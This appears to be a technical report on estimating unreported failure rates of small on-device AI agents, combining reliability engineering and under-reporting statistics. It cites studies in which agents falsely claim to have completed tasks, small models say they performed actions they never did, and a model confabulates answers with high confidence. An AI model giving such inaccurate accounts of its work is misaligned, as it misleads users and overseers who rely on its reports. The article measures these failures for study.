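# Estimating hidden failure rates of deployed small agent models from field data

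## Small agents and the errors nobody reports

A small agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, and that either fits on a user's phone or laptop or learned its behavior by imitating a larger model. A tool is any function the surrounding software lets the model trigger, such as sending a message, adding a calendar entry or moving a file. After the user makes a request, the model picks a tool and fills in the details, and the software executes the call and returns the result. These steps repeat until the model stops. A run is one attempt at one task, from request to end state. The agent's failure rate is the share of its runs that fail.

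Developers need to know an agent's failure rate to decide whether to release it, whether an update has made it worse, and which actions should wait for the user's approval. With conventional software, crash reports and complaints give them a rough idea of the rate. These reports are much less informative for small agents, because many failed runs look like successful ones and the runs happen on machines the developer cannot see. Estimating the rate from field data (evidence from real use) therefore takes methods from survey sampling and reliability engineering as well as machine learning.

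### How a large model becomes a small one

Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on August 10, 2026, is a current example. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists coding, document analysis and personal assistants among the model's uses. It has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Meta derived it from a much larger model, Muse Spark.

The main technique is distillation. A language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to give the token that actually follows a high score. In logit distillation, a smaller model (the student) instead learns to reproduce all the scores that a larger model (the teacher) gives. For Muse Glimmer, there are about 202,000 scores at each position in the text, which provide far more information than the correct token alone. IT-Online, which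 carried Meta's launch text, describes three stages: logit distillation from Muse Spark, then training on longer material with more agent tasks, then a mix of worked examples, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and the teacher scores it.

Quantization then shrinks the result by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Muse Glimmer needs over 55 gigabytes of memory at full precision, but its language model takes less than 20 at roughly four bits per parameter. On the page accompanying the compressed files, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta reports an average accuracy loss across 15 benchmarks of 0.2% for the larger of two compressed versions and 1.0% for the smaller. This average doesn't show whether the loss is spread across many kinds of task or concentrated in a few, and Meta warns of minor differences in edge cases.

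InfoQ's *Meta Open-Sources Muse Glimmer* recommends running the model on a Mac or PC with 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, which rules out phones. Phones run leaner models, such as Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced, which is due on Macs and some recent iPhones in fall 2026. It has 20 billion parameters but uses only one to four billion at a time, and it can call tools. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple distilled it from Google's Gemini models. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* describes a programming interface that lets other companies' apps use Apple's on-device model and give it tools to call.

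### What disappears with the server

When a model runs in a data center, every request passes through computers that its operator controls. The operator can keep a log, count errors, replay suspicious runs, or have someone read a sample of runs. Ordinary monitoring starts from that log. A model on a laptop produces no such central record unless somebody builds a way to collect one, and Muse Glimmer can work without a network connection. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation, the Android system service that runs the on-device model stores no record of the input or output after processing a request. This protects users, but it also means there may be nothing to examine after a wrong action unless the app kept its own log, and that log stays on the phone until someone has permission to move it.

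Some small agents run on servers. Several companies host Muse Glimmer, for example, and can log what passes through. But if the agent sends a message to Anna when the user meant a different Anna, the log shows only that the message was sent to Anna.

### Loud failures and silent ones

When a failure is loud, such as an app crash, a tool timeout or the agent declining the task, somebody knows at once that the job is not done. A silent failure is a run that ends wrongly without an error signal from the software or a report from the user. For example, the agent might message the wrong one of two contacts, book an appointment for the 12th instead of the 21st, or say it cancelled a subscription when the charges are continuing. A wrong date stops being a silent failure once the user reports it, even if the software never detects the error.

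*DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, gives more mundane examples. Agents produced the right result but wrote it to the wrong machine or directory, or chose the right machine but altered a value while copying it. Ordinary settings can also cause silent failures. A common program for running models locally divides its context, the amount of text it can hold, among parallel requests. In Meta's sample command for Muse Glimmer, four requests share 131,072 tokens, which leaves 32,768 for each. Meta warns that a request that runs out of room returns neither an answer nor an error.

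The most frequently measured unreported error is an agent saying it has completed a task when it has not. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with the resulting state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of large models. These false successes made up 45% to 48% of failed runs in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% of failed runs in telecom support, where the simulated user could check the state independently. False successes were about 6% of all runs.

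Advani found false success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of email, calendar, payment and shopping tasks that is closer to what a personal agent does. The sample includes only runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work, and only agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure, so the rate does not describe the benchmark as a whole.

Small models seem more prone to this than large ones. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent. When the models had no tools and the prompt didn't say so, they claimed in 8.7% of responses to have done something they hadn't, and in another 37.2% they promised something the system could not deliver. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in one of these ways in 4.4% of responses. The comparison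 is rough, because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the responses, including its own, and the automated checker tends to flag too much. But even after a harsh correction for false alarms, Tang and colleagues put the small models' combined rate at 31.5% or more. When given a scheduling tool, the small models still made no tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, leaving the user to find out when no reminder came.

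### Why users stay quiet

Users often don't notice an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in hidden ways. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks that found nothing, or misread evidence of the defect that was in front of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) covers three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, in which participants missed small but consequential errors in the agent's list of steps. A redesigned display let people find errors faster and left them more confident but had no meaningful effect on accuracy, so better displays may help less than one would hope. Study participants also have more reason to look for errors than someone who asks a phone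 to file a receipt while boarding a train.

Other users notice errors too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which agents returned control only after a consequential action had begun or finished. A user who learns in March that a January invoice went to an old address may not connect the mistake with the agent.

Some users probably blame themselves for the agent's errors. "Move the dentist to next Friday" can mean two different dates, and a user who finds the appointment on the wrong one can easily conclude that they worded the request badly. This is a guess based on how people phrase requests, and how often it happens is unknown.

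Some users also have no obvious place to report errors. Meta takes bug reports on Muse Glimmer through the model's page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts its files. Developers will find that page, but people using an assistant that another company built on Muse Glimmer may not know the model's name.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests that more serious errors may be more likely to go unreported. The study sorted failures into 23 categories from a corpus of 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, then surveyed 73 users. The failures that users rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. These ratings are perceptions, and the Reddit posts only describe failures that somebody noticed. Still, the findings are reason enough not to treat reported failures as a fair sample of all failures. The chance that a failed run leads to a report, called the reporting probability,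 may differ between kinds of failure and cannot be determined from a count of complaints.

### Whether the output gives the error away

A careful user could still catch errors if wrong outputs looked different from right ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested this in an August 2026 audit of the model that Apple opens to app developers. That model has about 3 billion parameters, and Apple (2025) describes an on-device model of that size trained to be stored at two bits per parameter. The auditors worked only through the public programming interface, on an ordinary laptop. They gave Apple's model and three similar open models the same factual questions, 110 questions built on a false premise, 150 answerable questions for comparison, and 310 texts to summarize.

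The right response to a false-premise question, such as one about a property of something that does not exist, is to decline or to correct the premise. Apple's model did so 30.9% of the time. In the other 69.1% of cases (95% confidence interval 60.0% to 77.3%), it confabulated (made up an answer) and rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100. The open models confabulated with that much confidence in 7.3% to 26.4% of cases. Apple's model also refused 18.4% of the harmless summarization requests, so it was not simply too willing to answer. Its stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because on factual questions it averaged 98.8 out of 100 for both.

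Pandey and colleagues then took 3,019 confident short answers, 858 right and 2,161 wrong, and trained a classifier to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones using 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. It reached an AUROC of 0.55. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1, so at 0.55 the classifier ranks about 45 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order.

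Repeated sampling did better. The auditors asked the model the same question five times and measured how much the answers agreed. This gave an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 for the best signal from a single answer. The method takes five times the computation, which is a burden on a battery-powered device, and it misses any error that the model repeats every time. With an agent, repeating a run also repeats its effects, unless the software can simulate the tools.

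The audit offers only suggestive evidence about small agents. It tested question answering and summarization, not actions, and a wrong calendar entry leaves something to check, unlike a wrong trivia answer. Its rates come from test sets, one of them built to invite confabulation, rather than from users' traffic, so the 69% does not measure how often iPhone users get a false answer. The auditors ran no user study, and their logs do not identify the model build, which matters now that Apple has a newer generation. An AUROC also cannot be converted into a failure rate, because it measures ranking, and the same value is possible whether one answer in ten is wrong or nine in ten.

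### Whether the agent notices

The text an agent writes while it works is another possible source of evidence. If agents remarked on results that looked wrong, developers could count the remarks. In October 2026, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether they do, using 24 multi-step tasks from a tool-use benchmark and inserting one of four faults between the agent and its tools. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter each produced an explicit error. The fourth fault let the call succeed but corrupted the returned value while keeping its form, for instance by shifting a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families ran 1,920 trials, a fifth of them with no fault.

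Agents treated explicit errors as problems in 91.3% of trials and plausible wrong values in 58.8%. The 58.8% looks worse given that they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials. If they would have raised false alarms at that same rate in the corrupted trials, whatever value was returned, then they reacted to the corruption itself in only about 44% of the corrupted trials without a false alarm, which is (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8). Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models that Kraishan tried it on. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, noticed problems less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points.

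Checking the end state would also have missed some of these errors. Corrupted runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, only slightly less often than two fault-free runs matched each other (63.3%). An agent that reads a wrong value without writing it anywhere can leave every file and booking correct and still repeat that value to the user.

The six models ran on servers and in simulated environments, so the percentages do not carry over to a phone. They also depend on a language model that read the agents' text and judged whether each agent had treated the result as a problem. This grader agreed with a human coder in 85.9% of 92 trials, but such a grader can miss the same problems as the agents it grades. The gap between explicit errors and wrong values is wide enough that it would remain even with considerable grading error. The gap matters for Muse Glimmer too,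 since Meta advertises that the model diagnoses and retries when a tool call "fails or returns an unexpected result." A good score on failed calls is poor evidence that a model handles unexpected results, because the two are separate abilities.

When a small agent sends a message to the wrong person, the developer may not find out from the phone, the user or the agent's output. The number of reported errors could therefore stay close to zero whatever the actual failure rate is.

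## Choosing which failure rate to estimate

An agent's failure rate depends on what counts as a failure, whether the rate is a share of steps, runs or devices, which release is measured, and who uses the agent and for what. The estimand is the quantity that a study is designed to estimate. Two teams with different estimands can get different rates from the same log without either making a mistake.

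### The example agent

The worked examples from here on use an invented agent that edits calendars and sends messages on 100,000 phones. Each phone makes ten runs a week, for a total of 1,000,000. Each week the developer receives 500 user reports that staff have confirmed as real failures, or one for every 2,000 runs. A real developer would not know the true failure rate, θ, but where a calculation needs it, the examples assume 1%, or 10,000 failed runs a week.

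### What counts as a failure, and who decides

In software reliability engineering, a failure occurs when a run's output does not meet the requirements, as Musa and Ackerman explained in *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989). The fault is the underlying defect, which must be fixed to stop the failure recurring. This definition of failure works well for a telephone exchange, which has a written specification. A personal agent has to do what the user meant, which a short request may not fully specify. Suppose a user asks the agent to tell Sam they are running late, and the message promises arrival in ten minutes, a figure the user never gave. Graders might disagree about whether that run failed.

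The developer therefore needs a written rule before anyone grades a run. For the example agent, a run fails if it leaves the calendar or messages in a state the user did not ask for, or if it tells the user something false about them. The second condition covers errors that leave every record correct. Declining a task also counts as a failure, though one the user can see. Asking "Which Sam?" and then messaging the right one does not count as a failure.

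Graders can study the log for errors that users often miss, but they have to guess the user's intention, which the user knows best. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) separates the failure from the procedure that judges it, because a new grading rule can change the measured rate while the agent stays the same.

Counting faults can't replace counting failures, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures per year of use, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A developer who has fixed 100 bugs in the example agent cannot tell how far θ has fallen without knowing how often users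 ran into each one.

### Steps, runs and devices

Suppose the example agent's runs average five tool calls, or steps, and each failed run contains exactly one wrong step. A device-week is one phone's use over one week, and it fails if at least one of its runs does. One week's log then supports all of these rates:

| Unit | Total | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 5,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
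| Run | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Device-week, if failures strike runs at random | 100,000 | about 9,560 | 9.6% |
| Device-week, if 1,000 phones fail on every run | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

The third row comes from 1 − 0.99^10, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs fails. Over a year of 520 runs, about 0.5% of phones would have no failures.

The step rate makes the agent look best, but it misses some failures. If the agent promises a reminder and never sets it, there is no wrong step to count. The step rate can also include harmless errors, such as a wrong call that the agent notices and reverses. The run is a better default because it corresponds to something the user asked for, and θ is a rate per run unless otherwise stated. The device-week rate is closer to what a customer experiences, but the last two rows show that it can't be calculated from the run rate alone, because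 it also depends on how failures cluster.

### Severity

A single failure rate gives equal weight to a reminder set five minutes late and a medical result sent to the wrong contact. One remedy is to multiply the probability of a bad event by its average severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this for breaches of constraints, such as a ban on destructive operations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. But an agent with low-severity breaches in 1% of runs and an agent with high-severity breaches in 0.25% of runs both score 0.0025, though few users would consider them equally safe.

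Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an average can hide rare catastrophes. This matters in practice for agents because, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most of their failures are benign but some are catastrophic.

Estimating a separate rate for each severity class avoids the problem. If 100 of the example agent's 10,000 weekly failures disclose private information to the wrong person, its rate of serious failures is 0.01% of runs. Musa and Ackerman suggested dividing the overall rate among severity classes this way, and urged suppliers to encourage customers to report minor failures as well as major ones. Without reports of minor failures, the split between classes reflects which failures people choose to report.

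### The release and the operational profile

A failure rate applies to one release, meaning a fixed combination of model weights, prompts, tools and surrounding software. Phones update on different days, so a week's log can mix two releases, and a run with no release number is weak evidence about either.

The failure rate also depends on how the agent is used. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described an operational profile as a quantitative account of how a system will be used. For an agent, this is the mix of tasks, users and conditions it meets, and how often each occurs. The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for each task type, weighted by that type's share of runs.

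Suppose 80% of the example agent's runs send messages and fail 0.5% of the time, while 20% edit calendars and fail 3% of the time. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%. In January, calendar edits rise to 40% of runs because people are entering the year's appointments. The overall rate rises to 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.5%, which adds 5,000 failures a week even though the agent has not changed.

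A shift like this can make a better release look worse. If a new release cuts both task rates by a tenth, to 0.45% and 2.7%, but comes out in January, its overall rate is 1.35%. It appears about a third worse than the December release, though it is better at both tasks. A fair comparison applies both releases' task rates to the same profile.

The developer must also decide whether to average over runs or over people. In the example, every phone runs the agent ten times a week, so the two averages agree. Real use is less even, so an average over runs mostly describes the heaviest users.

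### Whose failure rate?

In November 2026, Zhao argued that a model's reliability depends on who uses it, so no single figure can describe the model alone. Zhao used a standard definition of reliability as performing as required, without failure, under stated conditions. Because users give the model different tasks, they run into different faults. They may also require different things, so an email that suits one person may be a failure for another.

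With the task rates above, someone who only sends messages has a failure rate of 0.5%, and someone who edits the calendar in nine runs out of ten has a rate of 2.75%. These figures assume that a task is equally hard however people phrase it. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of a prompt, but not its meaning, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The experiment shows that two people with the same task mix could have different failure rates, though the 76-point change is the worst case from a search over formats and doesn't show how often real users' phrasing causes failures.

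In practice, nobody can measure a failure rate for one person. At a rate of 1%, a phone that makes 520 runs a year has about five failures, most of them probably unnoticed, and the release may change several times in that year. A developer can realistically estimate rates for groups, such as people who use the agent in a given language. Zhao accepts that there may be too little data on small groups, and that the right conclusion may then be that a claim is unsupported. Zhao's proposal is a research agenda that nobody has validated as a whole, and it covers language-model services, leaving full agents for later work.

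The most useful part of Zhao's work for a developer is the form of the claim. In Zhao's invented example, an operator accepts one version of a customer-support model, for a stated population of customers, only if the 95% upper confidence bound on severe failures per billing conversation is below 2.5%. Changing any of those terms can change whether the operator accepts the model.

### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a statistical model that incorporates the operational profile. The method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that represents the analyst's beliefs before testing, and updates it with test results.

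HIP-LLM has three levels. The lowest level consists of subdomains, such as basic Python problems, each with its own probability of success. Related subdomains form a domain, such as coding. HIP-LLM assumes that their success probabilities come from a shared distribution, and it infers the center and spread of that distribution as well. The estimate for a subdomain with 20 test results therefore also draws on results from related subdomains, while the estimate for one with 2,000 depends mostly on its own results. HIP-LLM treats domains as independent. It weights subdomains by their share of use to get a figure for each domain, then weights the domains to get a figure for the whole language model.

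HIP-LLM is "imprecise" because it uses a range of priors, since analysts rarely have grounds for choosing one exact prior. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses, and the analyst's earlier knowledge is worth one to three imaginary heads and one to three imaginary tails. The estimated chance of heads then lies between 4/14 and 6/14, or 29% and 43%. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the same priors give a range of 30.0% to 30.2%.

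HIP-LLM outputs a band of this kind around a whole probability distribution at each of the three levels. It also gives a band for the chance of completing any chosen number of future tasks without a failure.

The bands are only as relevant as the profile behind them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four commercial models on four benchmarks and weighted each benchmark by its size because they had no usage data. Reading comprehension got 85.1% of the weight and coding 14.9%. They describe the profile as simulated and meant only to demonstrate the method.

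They also varied the weights on the two reading tests. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other, so moving from a 90:10 mix to a 10:90 mix raises its failure rate from about 13% to 41%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change raises it only from about 11% to 15%. The GPT-4o figures illustrate the effect of weighting but are less reliable as a finding, because the paper's score table ranks GPT-4o last of four models on one test, while its description of the plots ranks it second on that test.

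More testing does not fix a wrong profile. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 tests per subdomain, the range of HIP-LLM's central estimates shrank to about a tenth of a percentage point, whether the weights were correct, slightly off or taken from the sizes of the test sets. A narrow range shows that the choice of prior no longer matters, but not whether the weights match real use.

A usage log can supply those weights. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends HIP-LLM to systems of several agents and gives a formula for estimating them. If m of M logged runs belong to a task type, its expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior belief. With s = 2, 2 calendar edits in 10 runs give a share of 17% to 33%, and 200 in 1,000 give 20.0% to 20.2%. The formula assumes that the logged runs resemble the rest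 of the runs. In their own experiment, Tunctürk and colleagues declared a 20:80 profile instead of using the formula.

### Failures that return on every run

HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts with a cleared memory and that outcomes are independent, given the success rates, so it excludes agent workflows. In the simplest case, each agent run has an independent 1% chance of failure. But some failures come from a persistent fault that makes later runs fail too.

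A model can fail because of how it handles a particular input. Tunctürk and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model read official pages on nine chemicals, ten times each, and list the hazard statements. It failed 30 of the 70 runs on the seven chemicals with several statements. All 30 failures came from three chemicals, on which it failed every run, so the 70 runs provided little more information than one run per chemical would have.

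On a phone, the fault can also lie in the agent's memory, such as a file of notes about the user. If the file links "Anna" to the wrong contact, every later message to Anna goes to the wrong person. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines 355 failures on tasks that agents had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judge traced 52% of the failures to a memory item the agent had followed, and in 20% of all the failures the item itself was wrong.

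Agents may have no way to notice such an error. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) altered memory entries by hand during runs that were otherwise going well. Agents often caught a change made midway through a run, but they never recovered when the changed fact dated from before a reset of the conversation history, because they had nothing left to check it against. The study is qualitative and gives no rates.

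Ordinary use can corrupt an agent's memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrite their notes into general lessons. Each rewrite builds on the last, so small errors compound. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the problems its notes came from.

A model can also fail more often for a while and then recover. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a long series of reading questions in one conversation and fitted a statistical model with three hidden states to the results. The success rates in those states were 95%, 66% and 16%, and stays in the worst state lasted about 16 questions on average. The evidence for distinct states is weak, since the three-state model predicted later answers only slightly better than one that assumed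 the answers were independent.

If a persistent fault makes 1,000 of the example agent's phones fail on every run, a developer learns no more from ten runs on one phone than from a single run, but would learn more from one run on each of ten phones.

They also make the failure rate depend on time. Suppose the example agent had no other failures, but each week the memory file became corrupted on 0.1% of the phones where it was still sound, and every later run on those phones failed. If nobody repaired the files, about 5% of phones would be failing after a year, and θ would have risen from almost zero to about 5% within a single release. A new release might not help, because an update can replace the model and leave the corrupted file in place. Tests on newly set-up phones would miss the problem.

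## What user reports can and cannot show

If an agent makes N runs, a share θ of them fail, and each failure leads to a report with probability ρ, the developer should expect N × θ × ρ reports. The example agent makes 1,000,000 runs a week and staff confirm 500 reports, so θ × ρ is about 0.05%.

User reports determine the product of the failure rate θ and the fraction of failures that users report, but not either factor separately. With one report per 2,000 runs, θ is 1% if users report 5% of failures, and 5% if they report 1%. At one extreme, users report every failure and θ is 0.05%. At the other, every run fails and users report one failure in 2,000. Ruling out even this last case requires other evidence, such as experience using the agent.

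The formula also assumes that each failed run produces at most one report and that staff weed out complaints about correct runs.

### Why more reports don't help

The number of reports varies by chance. When many runs each have a small, independent chance of producing a report, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a weekly count of 500, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is about 456 to 544. A year of similar weeks would produce 26,000 reports and reduce the margin of error from about 9% to about 1%, but only for the product θ × ρ.

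Statisticians call the loss of unreported cases thinning. If the number of failures has a Poisson distribution with mean λ (here N × θ), and users report each failure with probability ρ, then the number of reports has a Poisson distribution with mean λ × ρ. An agent with 10,000 expected failures and a 5% reporting probability therefore has the same distribution of report counts as an agent with 50,000 expected failures and a 1% reporting probability, so no test on the counts can distinguish the two.

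### The Pogit model

Analysts can try to separate λ from ρ by comparing groups of users. The Pogit model, which combines Poisson and logistic regression, has one equation for each:

log λ = α₀ + α₁x

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = β₀ + β₁w

Here x and w are covariates, or measured characteristics of each group. For the example agent, x might be the share of runs that edit the calendar, and w might be the size of the button for reporting a problem.

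Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, explain that when the equations for failure and reporting use the same covariates, every solution has a second that fits equally well, with the reporting rate ρ replaced by 1 − ρ. In the example, 10,000 failures with 5% reported fit exactly as well as 526 failures with 95% reported. An analyst can rule out one of the two solutions by including a covariate that affects reporting but not failure, or by knowing in advance whether some covariate raises or lowers reporting.

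Even then, the estimate can be very weak. Suppose the developer randomly gives three groups a small, medium or large report button, and each group makes 1,000,000 runs. The true θ is 1%, ρ is 5% with the small button, and each step up in size doubles the odds of a report. The expected report counts are 500, 952 and 1,739. A Pogit model with θ at 5% and ρ at 1% matches the first two counts if each step multiplies the odds by 1.92, and it predicts 1,799 reports for the third group. Only that gap of 60 reports, about 1.4 standard deviations, separates a 1% failure rate from a 5% one. More data would make the gap clearer, but the gap exists only if button size affects reporting exactly as the logistic equation assumes.

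Brennan and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulations with 50 observations and one covariate in each equation. The 95% interval for the reporting covariate's effect included zero no matter how strong the effect was, so the analyst could not tell whether the covariate raised or lowered reporting. In another simulation, the model fitted the reported counts well but got both λ and ρ wrong, so a good fit to the reports is not evidence that the estimated failure rate is right.

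They also tested the model on health data where they knew the true total. They treated hospital inpatient cases as the "reported" ones, hid the outpatient cases, and tried to recover it. For injuries from violence in the United States, they built in the assumption that men were more likely than women to be inpatients and pulled the estimated inpatient share toward 50%. The 90% intervals for that share still ran from almost 0% to almost 100%, but the estimated totals were closer to the truth than the uncorrected counts.

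The model did much better on diabetes care, but in that study Brennan and colleagues had pulled the average inpatient share toward its true value of 1%. In both studies they also chose the form of the equations after looking at the true data, and an agent developer would have neither advantage.

### Adding a prior or a validated subset

*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2019) extends the Pogit model to estimate tuberculosis cases in 557 regions of Brazil from 2012 to 2014. The hierarchical model adds random variation between regions, and neighboring regions inform each other's estimates. It uses unemployment, urbanization, crowding and the indigenous share of the population to predict the number of cases. To predict reporting, it uses the share of patients who began treatment within a day as a sign of how well funded local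 surveillance was.

No region had complete counts, so the data alone could not determine the overall level of reporting. Stoner and colleagues supplied that information through an informative prior, based on World Health Organization estimates that Brazil's detection rate was 84% to 91%. The prior was centered on 88%, with most of its weight between about 70% and 96%.

The results suggested that tens of thousands of cases a year may have gone unreported. Cases were about two-thirds as likely to be reported in regions where fewer than 10% of patients started treatment promptly as in regions where more than 90% did. That comparison draws on the data, but the national total depends heavily on the prior.

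In simulations by Stoner and colleagues, a confident prior centered on the wrong value produced intervals that missed the true counts. Swapping the covariates, so that the one that affected cases was used to explain reporting and vice versa, gave worse results than using no covariates, and the model could not detect the swap. This is a real danger for agents, because inexperienced users may both cause more failures and report fewer of them.

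A prior on ρ also narrows the estimate less for an agent than for tuberculosis. Moving ρ from 70% to 96% changes the estimated number of tuberculosis cases by a factor of about 1.4, but moving it from 1% to 5% for an agent changes the estimate of θ by a factor of five.

The alternative is to use a validated subset, a group of observations with complete counts. In the simulations, adding these counts reduced uncertainty more than tightening the prior did. For the example agent, the subset could be phones whose owners let staff check every run. The estimate then relies on the assumption that failures on those phones resemble failures on other phones, after adjusting for the covariates.

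Some epidemiologists have instead estimated ρ from how cases rise and fall over time. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (Slater and Bebeziqi, 2025) shows that this can work in a simple model of contagion, because missing reports weaken the link between one week's count and the next. But the estimate depends on the assumed pattern of transmission. One study had estimated that 33% of human papillomavirus cases in Girona, Spain, were reported, assuming that each week's cases depended only on the week before. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (Bracher, 2019) let the influence of past cases fade over several weeks and showed that any reporting probability from 33% to 100% then fitted equally well. Agent failures have no known pattern of transmission that would show which assumption to use.

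### Reporting fractions in medicine and road safety

Researchers in fields with long experience of under-reporting usually measure it by finding cases another way, then checking how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that did this for harmful reactions to medicines. The studies compared voluntary reports with the results of intensive searches for reactions, for example among hospital patients. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

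Those figures correspond to reporting probabilities of 6%, 18% and 2%, so ρ can vary widely within one field. With the example agent's 500 reports, θ would be 0.8%, 0.3% or 2.5% at these probabilities. There is no good reason to use them for the agent, though, since doctors and phone users report for different reasons.

Road safety researchers have also asked the public about unreported crashes. For the *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015), commissioned by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, interviewers called random telephone numbers and asked 32,734 people about crashes in the previous 12 months. Respondents described 2,299 crashes and said that 29.3% had not been reported to the police (weighted; 95% confidence interval 26.7% to 31.9%).

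That interval covers only sampling error. The response rate for crash interviews was 15.2%, and the interviewers did not check the answers against police files. A 1981 survey that did check found almost no police records of crashes that respondents called unreported, but it also failed to find records for about half of the crashes they said had been reported. Poor filing may explain some of the missing records.

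Respondents to a telephone survey said the police knew about 64% of vehicles damaged in crashes without injuries. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) later combined survey, insurance and police data in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* and concluded that police reports covered only about 40%. Insurers had received more claims than the survey implied, and police often file no report when the damage falls below a set value. Similarly, a user may complain about an agent, but the developer may never count the complaint as a confirmed failure.

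Warranty claims are a closer parallel to reports about a consumer product. They miss defects that owners tolerate, repair themselves or discover after the warranty ends. People also seem more likely to file insurance claims for larger losses. In the telephone survey, the median repair cost was $371 for the 18.5% of crashes that went unreported to insurers and about $2,000 for those that were reported. A claim might have brought a payment for the unreported crashes, but a user who reports a wrong calendar entry usually gets none.

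### Why a single multiplier misleads

If users report 5% of failures, a developer can multiply every count of reports by 20 only if ρ is the same for every group being compared. The crash data show that ρ can differ widely between groups. Blincoe and colleagues estimated the following shares for 2019. The first row counts vehicles and the others count people.

| Outcome | Missing from police reports |
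|---|---|
| Damage only | 59.7% |
| Minor injury | 33.9% |
| Moderate injury | 27.2% |
| Serious injury | 6.3% |
| Death | 0% |

Across all crashes, there were 2.14 for every one that the police reported. Multiplying the 33,621 fatal crashes by 2.14 would add about 38,000 that never happened.

Even severe harm can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national monitoring program received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. By contrast, the US vaccine reporting system captured 68% of paralytic polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, according to *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020). With agents, severe failures may even be reported less often than minor ones, as the *Babysitting AI Agents* survey suggested.

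Reporting also depends on who is affected. *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City* compared hospital and police records for people hurt on public roads and found that the police had recorded 61% of injured car occupants but only 8% of injured cyclists. A reporting rate measured in one place also can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. *Completeness of police reporting of traffic crashes in Nepal* found that police had recorded every death logged by local shopkeepers, while *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries* found that police recorded only one death in five on a road in Pakistan.

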